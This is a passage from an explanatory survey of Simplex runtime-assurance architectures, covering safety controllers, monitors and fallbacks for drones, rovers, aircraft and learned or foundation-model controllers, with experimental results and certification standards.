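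This works only if the vision system reports no car when the identification is uncertain. The original software often named the wrong car. When car 1 was driving alone, the software misidentified it about 3 percent of the time, as eleven different cars in all. Some of the construction paper had faded or was hard to tell apart on camera, so Crenshaw bought brighter paper. She also programmed the system to discard a sighting if the car would have had to exceed its top speed to get there, or if another car had just been in the same place.

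| Car | Correct reports, original system | Correct reports, revised system | No report, revised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.91% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 92% | 99.91% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.66% | 0.34% |

The revised system never reported any of these cars as a different one. With a new image about every 34 milliseconds, car 5 would still go missing from a report roughly once every ten seconds. Stopping the car each time would make it nearly useless, so the design stops it only after a short period without reports. A longer wait means fewer needless stops, but the car travels farther while its position is unknown.

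The trials tested the vision system, not the fallback. Crenshaw noted that she had never implemented the full design because the vision system already identified the cars so reliably that she hesitated to add code to a complicated testbed. She also saw a problem with stopping the cars, since the system is most likely to confuse two cars when they are close together, and stopping keeps them there.

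### Two computers on a drone

A fixed-wing drone needs a safety controller that can fly the aircraft. *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues, 2016) presented a two-computer design from the University of Kansas, much like System-Level Simplex. One of the designers, Heechul Yun, had earlier co-written the S3A paper with Mohan, Bak and Sha.

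The complex controller ran on an Nvidia Tegra TK1, which has four processor cores at 2.3 gigahertz and a 192-core graphics processor. The Tegra ran Linux, which has more than 15 million lines of code. The safety controller and the decision module ran on an Arduino Due, a hobbyist's board with one core at 80 megahertz and no operating system. The Arduino's small program was easier to verify, and its slower, less densely packed chip was less likely to have errors caused by cosmic radiation, which can flip bits in memory.

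The safety controller took over if the complex controller crashed, lost its connection, missed a deadline or sent an invalid output, such as a value that was not a number. The Arduino then rebooted the Tegra. To test this, Vivekanandan and colleagues connected the real computers to a simulated aircraft and killed the complex controller in mid-flight, and the aircraft survived. The team had put the electronics on three fixed-wing aircraft and a quadcopter, but tested this failure only in the simulation set-up.

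The design used the hardware side of Simplex without the safety region. If the complex controller had sent a valid and timely command to dive, the decision module would have passed it on. Vivekanandan and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not yet recognise unsafe states and left this for future work. The test therefore supports a claim about software that crashes, but not about software that keeps running and flies the aircraft badly.

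Even if the switch to the safety controller works perfectly, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. The closest it can come is to fly in circles. At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of v²/(g tan 30°), or about 71 metres, so the aircraft needs a clear space more than 140 metres across. The Arduino had the satellite navigation and motion sensors to fly such a circle. But the camera and radar were connected to the Tegra, so the safety controller could not detect a mast or another aircraft in its path while the Tegra rebooted.

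Another drone's fallback was to fly home. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a 2017 design in which virtualisation keeps the trusted and untrusted programs apart on a single multicore processor. The drone could keep flying after a cyberattack killed its flight controller, and it returned home if it detected a suspicious change to its flight plan. Like the Barron Associates wrapper that looked for an aircraft endlessly circling a waypoint, the flight-plan check catches a fault that a safety region would miss. But because the programs share a processor, the design lacks the protection against hardware faults that the Kansas team had wanted from a second computer.

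### Damage that changes how the plant moves

Separate computers do not help if damage to the vehicle makes the safety controller's model wrong. Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex for this case. They describe the plant by

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where f stands for everything the linear model leaves out. For an intact aircraft f is small, and damage makes it larger. A monitor estimates f by comparing the plant's actual motion with the motion the model predicts for the same command, then smoothing the result with a filter. Because the calculation uses whatever command the plant actually received, a bug in the complex controller does not disturb it. When Wang and colleagues simulated a controller that issued random commands, the monitor correctly showed no physical damage.

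The safety controller takes over if the estimate of f is larger than an intact plant could produce, or if the state is about to leave the safety region. The controller uses ordinary feedback, u = Kx, and subtracts the estimate of f to cancel the effect of the damage. If a damaged wheel rubs against the cart from the earlier examples, a command for 1 metre per second squared might produce only 0.6. The estimate then settles at −0.4, and the controller adds 0.4 to its command. With the filter that Wang and colleagues used for their simulated aircraft, the estimate would cover 63 percent of a sudden change within 0.01 seconds and 95 percent within 0.03 seconds.

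Because the correction is always slightly late, the damaged plant strays a little from the model's predicted path. Wang and colleagues calculated the largest possible deviation and moved the border of the safety region inwards by that amount. The more damage the design must tolerate, the smaller the region becomes, and it can disappear. They also showed how to enlarge the region by using several safety controllers with different gains and switching to one whose region contains the current state.

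All the tests were simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion or a pendulum. In 5,000 runs with damage at different moments, the monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds 99.9 percent of the time. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because the filter let only about a tenth of it through. In such a case, the safety controller would take over only once the aircraft reached the border of the safety region. In another run, the complex controller began issuing random commands after 0.25 seconds. The aircraft's state reached the border at 0.56 seconds, and the safety controller then kept the aircraft stable through physical failures at 1 and 2 seconds.

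The guarantee requires a known upper limit on the damage and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that the sensors and actuators keep working, so it excludes some of the failures engineers worry about most. RSimplex covers the cart's rubbing wheel, but not a worn motor that delivers half the commanded force or a jammed aileron, which is the usual example of damage that an adaptive flight controller should handle.

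### A rover with several fallbacks

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) considered robots with several controllers that depend on one another. Their team included Matthew Clark of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who had led the 2013 study of run time assurance, and John Schierman of Barron Associates, whose earlier wrappers had each protected one component independently.

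The example was a simulation of Quickbot, a small two-wheeled rover that had to visit a list of targets without hitting anything or running out of power. It had no map of the obstacles or the charging stations. A planner chose the next target and a navigation program steered towards it. The planner's fallback was to return to the last charging station the rover had passed, and the navigation program's was to retrace the recorded path. If an obstacle was too close, a further safety controller stopped the rover.

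The planner's fallback works only if the rover can get back to the charging station on a known amount of energy. The usual navigation program can't guarantee this because it might take a long detour, but navigation's fallback can because it retraces the rover's path. When the planner falls back, a direct signal therefore makes navigation fall back too, which Phan and colleagues call coordinated switching. Feiler and Li had handled a similar problem in the two-pendulum system by identifying bad combinations of controllers in advance. Phan and colleagues instead gave each component a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees, and used the contracts to prove that the whole system is safe. For ten components with one fallback each, this avoids analyzing 1,024 combinations separately.

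The rover has to turn back if its battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E + R + T + (1 + ε)F.

Here E is the most energy the rover could use before the next decision, R is the energy needed to undo that movement, T is the energy needed to turn around, and F is the energy used since the last charging station. ε allows for a return journey that uses more energy than the outward one. With a full battery set at 100 units, E and R were each 2.032 and T was 1.524. With ε at zero, the rover turned back once its battery held at most 5.588 units more than it had used on the way out.

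Phan and colleagues had the rover retrace its path by calculating the speed and turning rate that would bring it closest to the next recorded position and heading, which keeps errors small. If the rover instead repeated its old commands in reverse, small errors would accumulate. If it turned towards each recorded point and drove there in a straight line, it would cut corners and might hit something.

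In the simulation, the rover reached its first target and turned back on the way to the second with 29.07 units left. It arrived at the charging station with 0.07 units, recharged, and completed its mission by another route. The narrow margin shows that the rule does not send the rover back much too early, but also that the result depends heavily on ε. The return journey used about 27.5 units apart from the turn, so the rover would have run out of power if the return had used even 1 percent more than the outward journey. A real rover on carpet or gravel would need a larger ε, determined by measurement.

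Phan and colleagues proved that the rover would neither run out of power nor hit an obstacle, but the proof assumes that obstacles never move and that the rover can stop instantly. Instant stopping is a reasonable simplification for a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The assumption about obstacles is a more serious restriction, because the path back is safe only if nothing has moved into it since the rover passed.

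### Shared sensors, other robots and the return of control

A safety controller with its own computer can still lack independent information about its surroundings. In Crenshaw's laboratory, every controller depended on the same two cameras. The Kansas drone's safety controller had separate sensors, but they could not detect obstacles. Vivekanandan et al. and Wang et al. both left sensor faults for later work.

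Industrial vehicles avoid part of this problem by using simple sensors in restricted places. Fraichard describes container carriers in the port of Rotterdam and driverless shuttles in a nearby business park. Both follow fixed routes and brake when a range finder detects something ahead, and a bumper also stops them on contact. Engineers can check this fallback thoroughly, and it works because few people or objects should be on the route. According to Fraichard, collisions still occur because the vehicles do not allow for the obstacle's movement.

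Robots that share a workspace can safely get closer together if they know one another's fallbacks. The robot in the earlier example needed 4 metres because the oncoming object would not slow down. If the object is another robot that will also brake, each needs only 1 metre, so 2 metres between them is enough. But this shorter distance is safe only if both robots brake. If one has lost track of the other, or is an aircraft that falls back by circling, they may collide even though each is following its own safety rule. Two robots that swerve instead of braking may also swerve into each other.

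*Motion Control of Two Mobile Robots under Allowable Collisions* (2023) concludes that control barrier functions, which restrict a robot's commands to keep it out of forbidden states, cannot always prevent collisions. In an example with one fixed obstacle, the direction in which a robot started affected whether it could complete its task. The paper also concludes that robots moving in the same space will inevitably collide, so it redesigns their controllers to finish the task after a collision. Collisions are not inevitable for slow robots that always leave each other room to stop, but planning for them makes sense where a light bump does no harm.

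The designs also differ in when the complex controller may return. Phan and colleagues had the clearest condition, a full battery, which removes the reason for the fallback. In Crenshaw's laboratory, the existing collision filter stopped altering a car's commands once the car's path no longer crossed another's. The RSimplex procedure ends with the switch to the safety controller. This is sensible after permanent damage, but after a brief software fault it could leave the aircraft with reduced performance for the rest of the flight. The Kansas drone rebooted its main computer, which clears a fault caused by a stray particle. But if a sensor reading made the program crash, the same reading may crash it again as soon as it restarts.

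## 2017 to 2026: learned controllers and certification standards

By the late 2010s the complex controller was increasingly a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training. Engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the network will do in every state, so it is an obvious candidate for pairing with a trusted fallback. A complex controller that gets control back unchanged may soon repeat the mistake that made the safety controller take over, but engineers can keep training a neural network after a failure, which they could not do with ordinary code.

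### Retraining the network after a fallback

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) kept the verified safety controller and the switching condition. It added a rule for returning control to the neural network and a module that retrains the network while the safety controller is running the system. The original architecture had left a rejected controller off until somebody re-enabled it. Later designs that returned control had not tried to correct the controller first.

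The networks learn by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the result of each command and training adjusts the network towards commands that earn a higher total score. In Neural Simplex, the network keeps proposing commands during a fallback, but they never reach the plant. The adaptation module simulates each one for a single time step. A command that would have made the plant unrecoverable gets a large negative score, and any other command gets a score for performance.

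Phan and colleagues compared training with penalties to training the network on the safe commands that replaced its bad ones. They used a simulated pendulum and two training algorithms, trained each network for a million time steps, and then tested every network from the same 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on replacement commands issued an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties never did so in runs of 500 steps. The first group probably failed because it had never learned the consequences of its own mistakes. The test was harsh on that group, though, because it removed the correction, which engineers could keep in operation after training.

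The main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needed 0.2 metres to stop. It also had to stay 0.2 metres from every obstacle, plus a centimetre to allow for anything that stuck out between two sensor beams. So at top speed, the safety controller took over if the network's next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It braked, turned in a random clear direction and drove off. The network regained control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which ruled out another takeover for the next four steps.

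In 10,000 runs the safety controller took over in 456, and the network received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Initial training only | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
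| Issued an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on states the rover visited, helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table measures improvement on a familiar course. Even there, the retrained network needed the safety controller in 8 of 1,000 runs.

A second test used an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed once it is given, so the safety controller can only switch the pump off, and it must do so before an excessive dose. The team started with a deliberately undertrained network. The safety controller took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network issued an unrecoverable command every time and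 the retrained network never did. The guarantee covers only low blood glucose, because switching off the pump does not lower high glucose.

Changing flight software in service normally invalidates its verification. Neural Simplex avoids this problem because its safety argument relies on a verified safety controller and an accurate model of the plant, not on the neural network. Phan and colleagues left differences between the model and the real plant to future work.

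### Checking a plan instead of verifying a controller

Braking is an adequate fallback for a rover, but many plants need a more elaborate one. Although linear matrix inequalities can produce a verified safety controller for a linear plant, no equally direct method exists for nonlinear plants. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a verified safety controller. Co-author Stanley Bak had worked on controller sandboxes at Illinois.

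In Black-Box Simplex, the decision module always holds a stored plan, which is a sequence of commands it has already checked. At each step:

1. The complex controller proposes one command.
2. A backup controller, also unverified, proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The decision module simulates the new plan. It accepts the plan only if the plant would stay within its limits throughout, and would continue to do so if the last command went on forever.
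4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the stored plan.
5. The plant carries out the first command in the stored plan, and the decision module removes that command from the list.

The vehicle in the earlier example can brake at 5 metres per second squared and must stop before a wall at the 10-metre mark. Coasting for 0.1 seconds and then braking fully would stop it at 9.6 metres. If the two controllers propose this plan, the decision module stores it and the vehicle coasts to 3.2 metres. The complex controller then proposes coasting again. The decision module rejects this new plan because the vehicle would not stop until 10.4 metres, even with full braking afterwards. The vehicle instead follows the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake, and stops at 9.6 metres as predicted, even if the backup controller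 has a bug at this point.

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan. At every step the decision module either keeps the rest of the current plan, which is still safe, or replaces it with another safe plan. The plant therefore always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers do.

This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second result, which they call transparency. The complex controller stays in full control provided that its commands are always recoverable, that the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the decision module accepts every safe plan. A poor backup controller makes the system more cautious but not less safe.

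The trusted parts are now the decision module, the initial plan and the model of the plant. The model matters more than before because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands, which cannot respond to a gust that pushes the plant off course the way a feedback controller would. When the plant's behavior is uncertain, the decision module has to calculate every state the plant might reach under the plan, and this set usually grows with time.

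### Robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. At each step, both controllers searched for the best accelerations over the next ten steps, a method called model predictive control. The complex controller was designed to steer the robots to their targets, and the backup controller was designed to send them outwards. The team made both controllers unreliable by cutting the searches short. The decision module required the robots to stay at least 1.7 units apart and to finish on straight paths that would never cross.

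With seven robots, the backup controller proposed crossing paths at step 11, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve, the decision module rejected ten plans. All twelve robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The other simulation sent F-16s towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The backup controller came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic filled a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which earlier researchers had compressed into neural networks with some loss of accuracy. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covered encounters between two aircraft, so using it for whole groups was risky. Black-Box Simplex had to keep every pair at least 1,500 feet apart:

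| Aircraft | Closest approach with ACAS Xu networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The smaller distance for four aircraft is an improvement, because the aircraft made much smaller detours and still kept the required separation. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. Their margin of half a foot would offer little protection in real flight unless the required separation already allowed for wind and model errors.

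A laptop could calculate the reachable states of seven robots, with 28 state variables between them, in about 2 milliseconds. The F-16s took much more computation. The same laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. An F-16 turning at 3 degrees per second needs 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees, so real use would require faster code or several processors. If the checks finished late, the aircraft would safely follow stored plans, but the complex controller would seldom be in charge.

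### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Every design so far replaces the complex controller's command completely or leaves it alone. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. Suppose the plant obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and h(x) is a function that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its border. Given a proposed command u₀, the filter finds the permitted command u that solves

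minimise |u − u₀|² subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The term with ∇h is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing and α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly deep inside the region but not at all on the border. If some permitted command satisfies the constraint at each point in the region, h is a control barrier function.

For the vehicle and the wall, h can be the remaining distance minus the stopping distance, d − v²/10. If α(h) is 2h, the constraint becomes u ≤ 10h/v − 5. At 4 metres per second the stopping distance is 1.6 metres, which gives these limits:

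| Distance to the wall | Command the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 5.6 m | Anything up to full acceleration |
| 3.6 m | Coasting or braking |
| 2.6 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 1.6 m | Full braking only |

A switch would not intervene until just before the last of these distances, and would then brake fully. The filter starts braking earlier and more gently, which is easier on passengers and machinery and avoids chattering between two controllers. In a comparison by Hobbs and colleagues on a similar vehicle, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches. A steeper α lets the vehicle get closer before the filter acts, but makes its response more abrupt.

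The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the designer still has to find h, which can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function for a safety controller. In theory this kind of filter needs no safety controller, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend having one in case the computer finds no command that satisfies the constraint.

### A standard for unmanned aircraft

Regulators could not keep approving such systems case by case, and in 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. It offers manufacturers of unmanned aircraft a way to show a regulator that runtime assurance keeps a complex function acceptably safe. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. ASTM lists it as the active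 edition.

The revised standard defines a complex function as anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, whether a neural network or an ordinary car component with no aviation paperwork. The standard surrounds it with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A person may act as the complex function or as a recovery function. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the revision also allows filters.

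Developers derive requirements from the standard, write them into the specification of the larger system, and verify and validate them there. The trusted components must meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment, so the standard relaxes requirements only for the complex function. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and following it does not amount to certification. When ASTM wrote the revision, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft that contained complex functions.

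### NASA's comparison and proof

Manufacturers also wanted to know whether runtime assurance would save work. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration paid for a study by three companies, including Barron Associates. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) worked through the development of automatic landing software for a hypothetical electric air taxi. In the ordinary approach, the landing software had to meet a high assurance level. With runtime assurance, it could meet a low one, while the monitor, the switch and a simpler control program had to meet the high one.

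The team counted the tasks that each approach required. Runtime assurance reduced software tasks from 880 to 848, or from 1,024 to 983 under stricter rules, a reduction of about 4 percent in both cases. The aircraft and its systems required 110 tasks either way. The reduction could be much larger for updates, because engineers could change the landing software without verifying the monitor again. In one hypothetical case, an update required up to seven times fewer tasks.

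A count gives long and short tasks equal weight. Peterson and colleagues warned that defining the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort and recommended a further study to measure it. That effort could easily cancel a 4 percent saving on a first version, so the better argument for runtime assurance is that it helps with frequent updates, which was the SEI's original reason for wanting it.

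The study's fallback also assumed a highly trained pilot, because the simpler program left more of the flying to the person on board. Companies planning air taxis eventually wanted pilots with little training, so the advanced software itself would later have to be certified, perhaps using data collected during the early flights.

In 2024, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center took on the mathematical side. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to establish a general rule for Simplex systems. Let M be the condition the monitor checks, and let G be a condition under which the safety controller can take over. Engineers have to prove three things about their own system:

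1. It starts in a safe state in which M or G holds.
2. From any safe state, the complex controller keeps the plant safe for as long as the monitor lets it run, and G holds whenever M fails.
3. From any state in which G holds, the safety controller keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs.

The rule then guarantees that the whole system is always safe. If control can return to the complex controller, engineers must also prove that M holds each time control returns. The rule works when the complex controller is a neural network, because engineers can describe it by limits such as a maximum speed and do not need its equations.

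One example is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. An unverified controller flies it in an inner circle. If the drone strays into the surrounding ring, the safety controller turns it anticlockwise until it points at the centre, then flies it straight there. The ring must be as wide as the distance the drone can cover between two checks plus the diameter of its widest turn. A drone that flies at up to 12 metres per second along one axis and 16 along the other has a top speed of 20. If it turns at 0.25 radians per second and the monitor checks its position every half second, the ring must be 10 + 160 = 170 metres wide. The inner circle needs a radius of more than 224 metres, because otherwise the centre could lie inside the drone's turning circle and the drone would never point at it.

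Working through the proofs exposed requirements of this kind. In another example, where one drone follows a second, the team discovered a limit on the time between checks only while trying to prove the system safe. The models are simple, however. The airspace example ignores altitude and wind, and Slagel and colleagues did not address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial system.

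### Whether the monitor is really simpler

All this work assumes that the trusted parts are easier to verify than the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues argue that they generally are, because a safety mechanism does not have to pursue complicated performance goals. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace was less sure. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation on work for DARPA, he asked whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

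Cofer's project steered a taxiing aircraft with a neural network that used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Ordinary certification requires evidence that software contains no unintended functions. Engineers get this evidence partly by tracing code back to requirements, but no part of a neural network's code traces back to a requirement.

Collins therefore used several conventional monitors. One integrated velocity readings from satellite navigation, one found the centreline with traditional image processing, and one relied on inertial sensors. A selector used the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that they were correct. Slowing down shortened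 the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

To provoke failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened before the aircraft left the runway. They also intervened when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon.

This approach works for taxiing because halting is usually safe and the monitors only need to detect that the aircraft is drifting too far. Whether it extends to flight is less clear. Cofer listed collision avoidance, landing and rejected take-offs as further problems, and none of them has a fallback as simple as stopping. Black-Box Simplex partly addresses this by removing the need for a simple backup controller, but its decision module then has to simulate the plant accurately and in time, which is also difficult.

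### Foundation models

By 2026 the complex controller could include a foundation model, a very large network trained on broad collections of text, images or other data. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses Simplex to protect the system during operation. Its co-authors include Taylor Johnson, who had worked with Bak on real-time reachability.

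Zheng and colleagues separate a controller's capability from its authority. The learned part of the system may interpret the scene, reason about it and propose a plan, but it controls the vehicle only while a monitor confirms that the safety conditions hold. For a small violation, a filter or shield can block or change a single action. For a more serious one, such as a failed assumption about the sensors, a verified controller takes over and might brake a car or make a drone hover. They also want the monitor to react when the system's perception becomes too uncertain, even if no limit is near. Engineers would set some of those thresholds by testing, which cannot give the same guarantee as a proof.

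A pendulum's monitor needs only four numbers as input, but a self-driving car's monitor needs information about what is on the road, and may depend on the same learned perception as the controller. Zheng and colleagues propose having the learned components produce an explicit list of objects, positions and uncertainties that conventional software can check. However, if the perception system leaves a pedestrian off that list, the monitor can check the list correctly and still allow the car to hit the pedestrian.

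Making requirements precise is another open problem. Before a monitor can enforce an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance", the instruction has to become a precise condition that accounts for speed, weather and uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues suggest that foundation models could draft such conditions from regulations and engineering documents, if independent tools and people check the drafts. They also note that a certificate based on one version of a system is poorly suited to a system whose models, and the roads or airspace around it, keep changing. Replacing a component should require new evidence only for the claims that depend on it, but nobody yet has a general method for identifying those claims.
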